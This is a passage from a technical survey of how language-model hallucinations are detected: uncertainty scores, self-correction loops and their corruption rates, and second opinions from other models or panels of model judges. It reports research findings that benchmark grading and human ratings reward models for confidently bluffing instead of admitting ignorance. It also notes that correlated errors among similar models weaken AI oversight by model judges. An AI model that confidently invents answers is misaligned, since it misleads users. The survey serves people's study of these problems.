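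Kalai and colleagues argue that models often fail to say "I don't know" because of how tests are graded. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On 100 questions where it has a 30% chance of being right, a model that always guesses scores about 30 points and makes about 70 false statements. A model that always abstains makes no false statements but scores 0. Of ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

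They propose to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold t in the instructions. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model does best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper mistakenly prints 2.) The model with a 30% chance would then lose an average of 1.8 points per guess. Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the established tests that companies compete on, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench. They think extra tests for hallucination would not help much while the main ones still reward bluffing.

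Benchmarks clearly reward guessing, but how much of models' guessing this explains is less clear, because training can reward confidence too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers for training often prefer fluent, confident ones, so a reward based on their ratings can favour a plausible made-up answer over an admission of ignorance. Changing the benchmarks would not change that reward.

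*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) sets Kalai's account beside a more pessimistic one from Xu and colleagues, who proved in 2024 that no language model can match a computable ground truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid hallucination altogether by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. The two results are compatible because "I don't know" doesn't match the ground truth either. Kalai's result is more relevant to users, because an honest refusal harms them much less than an invented date.

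How well a penalty for wrong answers works also depends on how accurate the model's confidence is. If a model is 99% confident in a false answer, that answer will clear any reasonable threshold.

### Confident errors

Sampled answers often agree even when they are wrong. Pawar and colleagues found that when a model answered a question wrongly, its sampled answers all fell into a single group, giving zero semantic entropy, in 39% to 99% of cases. The share was lowest on a set of ambiguous questions and highest on summaries of invented financial texts. Token probabilities helped identify some of these errors, but depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of all such errors had a lower uncertainty score than the typical correct answer whose samples also agreed.

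*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by varying the prompt. Errors that persisted across versions were harder both to reduce and to detect by drawing out the model's uncertainty. The paper confusingly calls these persistent errors "confabulations", a word the literature on semantic entropy uses for the errors that semantic entropy can catch.

Tong and colleagues sorted errors on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, by cause. They attributed 47.6% to wrong knowledge, where the model has learned a false association and repeats it consistently, and only 2.4% to unstable inference, where the answer changes from sample to sample. Their categories are approximate, but the results suggest that asking the model the same question again is a poor way to find errors of general knowledge.

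Sometimes a model has learned the right fact but still gives the wrong answer because something in the question misleads it. In one of the paper's examples, the model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician on the Warner Bros. label who did not play with a group called the All-Stars. Clapton did play with them, so the answer is Stewart, but the model picks Clapton, perhaps because its training text linked him more strongly with the label.

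Tong and colleagues built a detector for this kind of mistake. It blanks out each short phrase in the question and measures how far the model's preference shifts between the answer it gave and an alternative. It then deletes the most influential phrase and repeats the measurement. If a misleading phrase caused an error, removing it should shift the model's preference to the right answer. If the original answer was right, removing the phrase that supported it should leave the model with little preference between the two answers. A classifier trained on these shifts and the model's activations then predicts whether the original answer is wrong.

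With Llama 3.1 8B, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions about scientists where the model had demonstrably learned the relevant facts, and 0.794 on the full set. The drop makes sense because deleting a phrase can't bring out a fact the model never learned.

On TriviaQA, one version of the test gave an AUROC of 0.965, but the model was choosing between two answers, one of which was always correct, and the detector used the answer the model rejected as its alternative. Someone checking a legal memo has no second version that is guaranteed to be right whenever the first is wrong. Without the alternative, the AUROC fell to 0.896, still well above the 0.708 for semantic entropy and 0.747 for SelfCheckGPT in the paper's main TriviaQA comparison. The effect of removing the alternative varied widely on other tasks. On questions about short passages, where another language model had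 invented the alternative, the AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.873 for Llama and from 0.907 to 0.728 for Qwen. On school mathematics, Llama's AUROC rose slightly.

The result is encouraging for detecting confident errors in short factual answers, but the method requires marked training examples, access to the model's internals and many runs of the model per question.

### When good answers differ

Open-ended work creates the opposite problem, because answers can vary without any of them being wrong. Pawar and colleagues give the example of asking how many jurors sit in a criminal trial. The accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives all four in turn looks unsure but has made no mistake. Longer texts vary even more. Ten good notices about the footbridge might each include a detail that the others leave out. No two would then mean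 exactly the same thing, so semantic entropy would be at its maximum.

One remedy is to compare claims instead of whole answers. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write biographies and descriptions of scientific and geographical subjects, then sampled ten more responses to each prompt. Another model split each text into single claims. The simplest score for a claim is the average probability that each of the other samples implies it, as estimated by a model trained to judge implication. If eight of the ten samples clearly support a claim and two do not, it scores about 0.8.

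This simple score was the best or within 0.01 of the best in all ten combinations of model and dataset. The top AUROC in each combination was between 0.67 and 0.80 for claims. For whole sentences, which often mix true and false claims, it never exceeded 0.716.

A more elaborate method, based on the long-text version of semantic entropy, turns each claim into a question and checks whether the model answers it consistently. It scored only 0.56 to 0.65. Bouchard and colleagues attribute the low scores to questions with several right answers. For example, the method might turn the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor into the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", to which "comedian" and "writer" are equally good answers.

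Claim scores can also be used to edit a text. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. In a set of 100 claims, that would leave about 45 true claims and 5 false ones, down from 72 true and 28 false. The filter removes about 23 false claims, but it also removes about 27 true ones. In the footbridge notice, if only two of ten drafts mention the limit of ten people, the limit scores 0.2 and is among the first claims removed.

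Comparing drafts could also reveal an omission if most of the other drafts mention the limit and this one doesn't. The study graded claims only for factual accuracy, so its figures don't measure how well comparison would find omissions.

An uncertainty score also depends on how the method treats samples that don't mention a claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) applies semantic entropy to a single claim by sorting 25 further samples into those that support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computing the entropy across the three groups. If the claim is that a bridge is popular with school groups and no sample mentions this, all 25 go in the "neither" group and the entropy is 0, the same as if all 25 had supported the claim. A score based on the share of samples that support the claim would distinguish these two cases, but it would also give low scores to true but unusual details.

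*CheckEmbed* (Besta, Paleari and colleagues, 2024) measures how similar whole answers are to one another. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and the system measures how close the lists are. The researchers tested it on 238 passages based on Wikipedia articles, in which people had marked every sentence for accuracy. The rank correlation between the system's score and a passage's accuracy was 0.73 to 0.76, depending on the embedding model, compared with 0.74 for the best version of SelfCheckGPT. The system's advantage is mainly speed, since it needs one embedding per answer and no sentence-by-sentence comparison.

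Comparing the similarity of whole answers is a poor way to detect small errors. Pawar and colleagues also grouped answers by their embeddings, and their method failed on financial summaries that contained similar names and nearby figures. A notice containing 1947 and an otherwise identical one containing 1974 are likely to have almost the same embedding. And if two good answers differ in content as well as wording, their embeddings will differ too. CheckEmbed is therefore better suited to tasks such as extracting definitions from a contract, where the wording can vary but the content should be the same each time.

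### Programs that disagree

Computer code is a case where disagreement proves that something is wrong. If a task has one correct output for each input, and two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them has a bug. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a bound. Let E be the chance that a program the model writes is wrong on a typical input, and let I, the incoherence, be the chance that two such programs disagree. Disagreement requires the first program to be wrong or the second to be, so

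I ≤ E + E = 2E

If two programs disagree on 30% of inputs, their average error rate is at least 15%. Calculating this minimum requires running the programs, but not knowing the right outputs.

Valentin and colleagues tried this with 16 models on two sets of short programming tasks, generating ten programs per task. In one set, disagreement among the programs revealed 69% of the tasks on which a model sometimes erred, and in the other 66%, with no false alarms in either. Generating fifty programs per task instead of ten raised the detection rate by 8 percentage points. The remaining errors went unnoticed because the sampled programs agreed on the test inputs, which can happen when they all share a bug. Ranking the models by incoherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by correctness.

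The guarantee holds only if the task has a single correct output. "Sort these names" may not qualify if the customer hasn't said how to handle accents, since two programs could then differ and both be acceptable. In prose, it applies only to the parts that answer a question with one right answer, such as the year the footbridge opened. If the shares of 70%, 20% and 10% in the earlier example are the model's true probabilities, two answers disagree with probability 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46, so at least 23% of the model's answers to that question must be wrong. The actual figure is 80%, because most of the answers give the wrong year, 1947.

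## Asking a model to correct its own answer

When sampled answers disagree, something is wrong, but somebody still has to fix it. The cheapest way to try is to send the answer back to the model that wrote it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, used a common form of this loop, with three prompts:

1. Answer the question.
2. Review the answer and report any serious problems.
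3. Answer the question again in light of the review.

The last two steps can repeat. Researchers call this loop intrinsic self-correction if it receives no outside information, such as an error message from a test or a correction from a user. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) describes the model as both the controller and the plant, the engineering term for the system being controlled. The model's review of its own answer is also the loop's only measurement.

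### Correction and corruption

A revision can make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, and the change in accuracy shows only the net effect. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) counts the two kinds of change separately. Let p₀ be the share of answers that are right before the revision. The correction rate c is the share of wrong answers that the revision makes right, and the corruption rate g is the share of right answers that it makes wrong.

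Out of N answers, N(1 − p₀) start out wrong, and the revision corrects N(1 − p₀)c of them. The other Np₀ start out right, and it corrupts Np₀g of those. Subtracting and dividing by N gives the change in accuracy:

p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀g

The revision therefore helps only if

c/g > p₀/(1 − p₀)

The right-hand side is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. Since c cannot exceed 1, a model that starts at 95% will lose accuracy whenever it corrupts more than 1/19 (5.3%) of its right answers, even if it fixes every wrong one.

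Suppose a model reviewing its own answers corrects 40% of the wrong ones and makes 5% of the right ones wrong. Its accuracy would rise by 6.25 percentage points if it started at 75%, but fall by 2.75 points if it started at 95%.

This is a problem for long texts, in which most statements are usually sound. In a memo with 40 sound claims and 2 false ones, a revision that fixes half of the false claims and spoils 5% of the sound ones removes one error and adds two. Reitich's accounting needs only a yes-or-no rule for success that stays the same before and after the revision, not an answer key, so it can be applied to single claims or to the items on a checklist.

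Reitich also reports counts for a related procedure, in which one model solves a problem again after reading another model's solution. On 500 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers after reading Mistral's solutions, but it also replaced 114 of its 419 right answers with wrong ones. Its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. The ratio of its correction rate to its corruption rate (c/g) was 1.5, and breaking even required 5.2. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and corrupted 10 of its 173 right ones, which raised its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. Much of that gain may be copying, since Llama alone scored 83.8% on the same problems.

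Reitich also had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. The revision broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material that Mistral had written for the task, revision broke 100. The rates thus depend on the procedure and the tasks as well as the model.

### GPT-4 and the answer key

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 200 school maths problems. It got 191 right at first, 183 after one round of self-correction and 178 after two. When they used an answer key to stop the model from revising answers that were already right, without giving it any solutions, its score rose from 191 to 195.

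As Reitich points out, the version with the key could not corrupt any right answers, so it must have corrected exactly four of the nine wrong ones. The unaided version could have corrected from none to all nine, and must have corrupted between 8 and 17 right answers. The published totals can't narrow these ranges further.

Several earlier papers had reported that self-correction works. Huang and colleagues found that some of them had used answer keys in this way, and that another had put fuller instructions in the revision prompt than in the first prompt. With that paper's prompts, self-correction raised the score on a constrained writing task from 53.0 to 61.1. When the first prompt included the full instructions, the first attempt scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

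Asking a model to review its answers can itself make them less accurate. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after such a request. The wrong options often looked relevant, and the prompt seems to have pushed the model towards switching. Zhang (2026) later compared five wordings of the request on 11 models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, starting from the same first answers to yes-or-no questions. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral wording lowered it the least, and forceful requests to change the answer added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

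### Repeating the loop

If one round of revision helps, more rounds might help further. Liu and Meng treat the repeated loop as a two-state Markov model, in which an answer's chance of being right after the next round depends only on whether it is right now. If c and g stay the same, this is Miranda's model of a text that goes off track and recovers, with g as the error rate and c as the chance of recovery. The share of right answers, p, stops changing when corrections and corruptions balance, so that (1 − p)c = pg, which gives

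p = c/(c + g)

The distance to this limit shrinks by a factor of 1 − c − g each round. With c at 40% and g at 5%, the limit is 88.9%. A model that starts at 75% rises toward that limit, reaching 81.3% and then 84.7%, while one that starts at 95% falls toward it, reaching 92.3% and then 90.7%. This is equivalent to the break-even rule, because a revision helps only while accuracy is below the limit, c/(c + g).

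In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction on eight models. They estimated the rates from a single round, and the resulting curves closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, the models still converged to the same final accuracy.

Fixed rates are a strong assumption, though, because some errors are easier to fix than others. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers. In each round, it has an 80% chance of fixing each of 50 of them and no chance of fixing the other 50. On average, the first round corrects 40, so c looks like 40%. Only 10 of the remaining 60 wrong answers are fixable, so the second round corrects 8 of the 60, or 13%. A fixed rate of 40% would have predicted 24 corrections.

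Many rounds of revision can still help if the task has a single answer. In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran a small reasoning model through long chains of revision on 60 competition maths problems. The model had failed nine of them even by majority vote over many attempts. Voting over the revised answers solved five of the nine, one of them after 80 rounds and about 10 million tokens. Voting can work even when g is larger than c, because the right answers all agree while the wrong ones differ. If 30% of runs end at the right answer and the rest are spread evenly over ten wrong ones, the right answer wins. Such a vote is impossible for legal memos, since no two runs would produce the same memo.

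### Do reasoning models do better?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they often recheck steps as they go. When then asked to revise their answers, the best of them change fewer right answers to wrong ones than GPT-4 did, but their gains are mostly small.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Zhang tested 29 open models, some of them reasoning models. Both published enough to calculate the rates:

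| Model and task | Right at first | c | g | c/g | Needed to break even | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, school maths (Zhang) | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 10.7 | 12.3 | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school maths (Zhang) | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 11.5 | 3.9 | 86.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, hard reasoning puzzles (Stav and colleagues) | 80.9% | 9.4% | 0.5% | 19 | 4.2 | 82.3% |
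| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas (Stav and colleagues) | 75.6% | 73.7% | 0% | – | 3.1 | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert multiple choice (Stav and colleagues) | 11.0% | 12.4% | 77.3% | 0.16 | 0.12 | 13.5% |

Phi-4 and the DeepSeek model have almost the same ratio of correction to corruption, but revision hurts Phi-4 slightly because it has fewer errors left to fix. (About half of Phi-4's first attempts also ran out of their token allowance, so these figures don't describe the model at its best.)

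Claude Haiku 4.5 does very well on logical formulas, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. These values are hard to find but easy to check, so the review step can test whether an answer is correct. On expert multiple-choice questions, the same model abandoned 77% of its right answers, yet its score rose slightly because it had so few to lose. The gain was not statistically significant, and the model seems to have been swapping one guess for another.

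Liu and Meng found that few models could revise their answers without losing accuracy. On three reasoning datasets, only o3-mini gained much, at 3.4 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini broke even, while the rest, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. The models that avoided a loss changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones (the corruption rate). This threshold holds only for models that start out accurate, as the DeepSeek model in the table shows. A prompt that put verification first cut GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate from 2% to 0% and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2.

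Some apparent gains come from formatting rather than reasoning. A grading program may mark a first answer wrong because it can't read it, then accept the same answer once a revision has fixed the format. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates such cases from real changes of content, and attributes nearly all the variation in its small and mid-sized models' gains to format. In Zhang's tests, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on school maths even though it changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. The starting score is so low that format fixes may account for part of this gain too.

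Reasoning models may gain little from being asked to correct an answer because they have already made the easy corrections while reasoning. Even those corrections added little in *First Try Matters* (2025), which found that across eight reasoning models, the text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The remaining errors may also be harder to correct. In Li (2025), *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a stronger model corrected 16.7% of its errors and a weaker one 26.8%.

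Most of these tests have one right answer per question. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is closer to open-ended work, with 1,000 problems that include law essays and humanities questions. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded each answer against a checklist averaging about ten items. Over five turns of unaided revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, ending at 31.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. When the researchers told the models which checklist items they had failed, most of the large models scored above 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%.

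Lee and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is finding what needs to change. This is probably right, but the comparison overstates the models' ability to correct their answers, because a checklist item can reveal the correction. For example, telling a model that its footbridge notice omits the limit of ten people also gives it the missing fact.

### Training a model to notice its own mistakes

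Models often fail to correct an error in their own output, even though they correct the same error when it comes from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested 14 models and found an average rate of 64.5% for this blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the rate by 89.3%, so the models could often correct errors that they did not correct unprompted. The paper links the blind spot to ordinary training text, which shows finished work and has few examples of a writer making a mistake and then fixing it.

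One obvious remedy is to put mistakes and corrections into the training data. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. In a fifth of the worked solutions, the researchers replaced one to four steps with wrong ones, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step. They trained the models to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error.

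The models learned to recognise the planted errors but mostly failed to recognise natural ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 flagged 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural errors, which came from a version of the model trained on clean solutions. On multiplication, Gemma 3 flagged 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 did better on multiplication, flagging 78% of natural errors, but it corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the same wrong step.

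Unrealistic planted errors don't explain this. For multiplication, the researchers checked that their method could reproduce at least 95% of the models' natural errors digit for digit. The errors differed in context, because planted errors were placed at random, whereas a natural error occurs where the model's own calculation leads to it. Repeating that calculation tends to produce the error again.

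The researchers think this helps to explain why reinforcement learning has worked better. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, including its errors, and earns a reward when it recovers from them. The researchers did not train a model this way for comparison, so their experiment shows why one alternative fails but does not test their explanation for reinforcement learning's success. Reinforcement learning also needs a way to check whether the final answer is right, which exists for Sudoku but not for most memos.

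### Typed errors, stopping rules and rollback

Another approach improves the correction loop without changing the model. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) replaces "please reconsider" with an error signal that includes the error's type, severity and location. The type is an arithmetic slip, a gap in the logic or a doubtful premise, and each type has its own repair instruction.

Severity combines three measurements: disagreement among five sampled answers, the model's lowest stated confidence in any step, and whether the model finds a step that doesn't follow from the one before. In the paper's example, a shop takes 20% off a price and then 15% off the reduced price, and the model adds the two to get 35%. (The right answer is 32%, since 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68.) Three of the five samples agree, the lowest confidence is 35%, and the logic check fails, so the severity is

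0.4 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.64

A severity score above 0.3 triggers a repair. If the score is above 0.7, the model rewrites everything from the faulty step onwards. Between 0.3 and 0.7, it makes a minimal edit, which should keep the corruption rate down. The loop stops when severity changes by less than 0.05, when the answer flips back to an earlier one, or after three rounds. If severity rises by more than 0.1, the system restores the previous version.

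This raised GPT-4's accuracy on the paper's own set of 440 tasks from 58.4% to 79.8%, compared with 73.6% for the best rival method. Removing the error detector lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, and removing rollback lowered it by 2.7. The system fixed 78.3% of arithmetic errors but only 54.2% of false premises, which are likely to matter more in a memo.

These results probably overstate how well the design works, because most of the 440 tasks contain a planted error, and planted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own. On two public benchmarks, the lead over the best competing method shrank from 6.2 points to 3.2. All three measurements also come from the model under test. If the model had answered 35% in all five samples, reported 95% confidence and found no fault in the logic, the severity would have been about 0.02 and the wrong discount would have gone uncorrected.

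Stopping rules depend on this too. Liu, Zheng and colleagues examined an earlier design that accepts a solution once it passes five self-reviews in a row and gives up after ten failures in a row. For small models on hard problems, giving up too early did more harm than accepting wrong solutions.

A system can also decide whether to revise its first answer. Zhang trained a gate to make this decision from confidence scores and other features of that answer. For Qwen2.5 7B on yes-or-no questions, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. For a Qwen3 coding model on questions about cause and effect, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate produced none of that gain. Zhang describes the gate results as exploratory.

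### What the control vocabulary adds

Much of the control-theory vocabulary in *CyberCorrect* only renames parts of self-correction. The paper calls the model the plant, the revision prompt the control input, and making a good answer worse overshoot. Its reference is "error-free output", which isn't a quantity, so the error can't be calculated by subtracting the actual output from it. The paper likens rollback to the protection built into controllers with integral action, but that protection stops a running total of past errors from growing too large, and *CyberCorrect* keeps no such total. The break-even rule doesn't need control theory either, since Reitich derived it by counting answers.

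The vocabulary of feedback loops is useful when it makes people ask what the loop measures, because a loop can revise an answer without measuring anything. In the Codenames word game, where many clues are acceptable, Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. A model can also revise an answer successfully without first detecting an error. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025) reports that when models successfully revised stereotyped answers, they could correctly identify the stereotype in at most 67% of cases.

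Control theory also separates stability from accuracy, which are easy to confuse when a model keeps approving its own answer. The heater that took its own setting as a temperature reading was stable, but the room was at 15 degrees. *False Fixed Points* (2025) argues that some errors are stable and internally coherent. When the researchers probed the internal states of three open models, confident wrong answers were not consistently easier to dislodge than confident right ones. CyberCorrect's "convergence rate" counts the tasks on which the severity score stops changing, so a wrong answer that the model approves twice counts as converged.

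## Second opinions from other models

A model that assigns high probability to a wrong date will repeat it when asked again and approve it when asked to check it. A second model, trained by another company on partly different text, may give a different date. If one model gives 1947 as the year a footbridge opened and another gives 1974, at least one is wrong, and the user knows to look up the opening date.

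A second model helps most when it is right on the questions the first gets wrong. Suppose each model gets 20% of questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the second will be right on 80% of the questions the first gets wrong. If both fail on the same 20%, comparing their answers exposes an error only when the wrong answers differ.

### Reading another model's answer

The obvious way to consult a second model is to have it answer the question too. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a cheaper way, in which the second model writes nothing. It reads the question and the first model's answer once, and computes the probability that it would have given to each token of the answer. If the answer has T tokens and these probabilities are pₜ, the cross-model perplexity is

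CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ)

This is ordinary perplexity, except that one model writes the tokens and another supplies the probabilities. If the second model gives each token of a three-token answer a probability of 0.9, CMP is 1.11. If it instead gives the last token, a wrong year, a probability of only 0.01, CMP rises to about 5. The first model may have given that year a probability of 0.99, so its own perplexity would not reveal the error.

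The same reading also gives cross-model entropy, which is the entropy of the second model's predictions averaged over all positions. It measures how uncertain the second model is about each next token, regardless of which token the first model produced there.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, cross-model perplexity reached a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. In one pairing, OLMo 7B's own entropy scored 0.50, no better than guessing, while Qwen2.5 7B's perplexity on OLMo's answers scored 0.90. The advantage was smaller on school maths (0.62 against 0.58), and the first model's own entropy did slightly better on trivia questions without a supporting passage (0.78 against 0.75). All seven models were small (270 million to 8 billion parameters), so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

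The method can fail badly when both models lack the same knowledge. When Qwen2.5 7B read Mistral 7B's answers to trivia questions with a supporting passage, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy achieved 0.85. A stronger second model helped on those questions, but on MMLU a model of the same size from another family worked just as well as a stronger one.

The second model can also write its own answer, which is then compared with the first. This takes more compute than cross-model perplexity but can work much better. In pairs where one model was clearly more accurate, comparing answers scored 0.90 on school maths, against 0.62 for cross-model perplexity. On MMLU the two methods were almost equal. Asking the second model whether the answer was correct scored only 0.52 on MMLU.

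Cross-model perplexity (CMP) works less well on long texts because it averages over every token and penalises unexpected wording as well as wrong facts. In a 1,000-token memo where every token has a probability of 0.9, lowering one token's probability to 0.01 raises CMP only from 1.111 to 1.116. A checker would have to score each claim separately to detect an error such as a wrong date.

### Comparing several models' answers

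Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare the meanings of whole answers. Their method, developed largely at MIT, has three steps:

1. Sample several answers from the model under test and measure how much they differ from one another.
2. Sample answers from other models of similar size and measure how much the tested model's answers differ from theirs.
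3. Subtract the first figure from the second. The result is the epistemic uncertainty, which here means doubt about whether this was the right model to ask.

Total uncertainty, the combined measure, is the sum of the results of steps 1 and 3, so it equals the result of step 2. Suppose a model always answers 1947, while three of four other models answer 1974 and the fourth answers 1947. If matching answers differ by 0 and conflicting ones by 1, the model's disagreement with itself is 0 and its total uncertainty is 0.75, while its semantic entropy would be 0.

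Total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.70 for GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, compared with 0.59 for self-disagreement alone. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 0.58 and 0.53. Across ten tasks and five small models, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.75. The researchers measured similarity with embeddings, so the method probably shares CheckEmbed's weakness with small errors such as a wrong date.

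The method is weaker on open-ended tasks, where models can disagree without any of them being wrong. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions and allow varied answers, total uncertainty scored between 0.46 and 0.63, depending on the model. On summaries, epistemic uncertainty alone scored 0.31 for Qwen2.5 7B, which means the other models tended to disagree with Qwen more when its summary was good. A strong model's correct answers can look wrong when the other models are weaker, and Qwen was much the best of the five at this task, with 48% of its summaries correct against 20% or less for the others.

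### How much independent evidence a panel provides

In MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says that the easiest way to assemble a suitable group was to take models trained by different companies. How well this works depends on their error correlation, the degree to which they are wrong on the same items. To calculate it, write 1 for each item that a model gets wrong and 0 for each that it gets right, then take the ordinary correlation, r, between two models' lists. If both models have an error rate of e, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

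e + r(1 − e)

If e is 20% and r is 0.5, this is 60%. The second model is then right on 40% of the first model's errors, compared with 80% if their errors were independent.

The same correlation reduces the value of a panel of judges, which are models that assess outputs, for example by choosing the better of two answers. Let v be the variance of each judge's error. Averaging n independent judges reduces the variance to v/n. If every pair has a correlation of r, the variance of the average is instead

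(v/n)(1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance:

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied this formula to ten judges, made by giving five small open models two prompts each, and to three frontier judges from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). The frontier judges were 91–93% accurate, but their errors overlapped far more than those of the small-model judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product data for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt.

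| Panel | Judges | Mean r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Models from seven companies (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Models and prompts for product data (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so even a hundred judges like the three frontier ones would be equivalent to fewer than 1.8 independent judges. *RoPoLL* (2026) puts this ceiling at about 2.0 on two sets of human-rated answers and 1.4 on a set rated by GPT-4. People's errors are also correlated, but less strongly. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

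The effective number describes how precise an average is, not how often the majority is right. It matters when people use judges to compare two AI systems. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, treating every vote as independent gave a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples. Counting each pair of answers once, however many judges voted on it, reduced this to 52%.

Models' forecast errors can be highly correlated even if the models share no misconceptions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no events, found a mean error correlation of 0.77, and concluded that the three work almost as a single forecaster. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so the shared outcome alone makes the errors correlate. If two forecasters independently picked random numbers around 50%, with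 a standard deviation of 20 points, for events that happen half the time, the variance of each one's errors would be 0.04 from the forecasts plus 0.25 from the shared outcomes, giving a correlation of 0.86. Better evidence of a common bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

### Why better models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results, one with 349 models and the other, Helm, with 71. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time, while picking wrong options at random would have produced 33% agreement. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

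The researchers then estimated how the models' characteristics affected this agreement. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree about 60% of the time when both were wrong. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate, the figure would be about 74%. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company added 7 points and a shared architecture added 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5.

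Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Accuracy alone makes models agree, so the researchers had to correct for it. Two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. Their measure, CAPA, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

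The measure is 0 for models that agree no more than independent models would. It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

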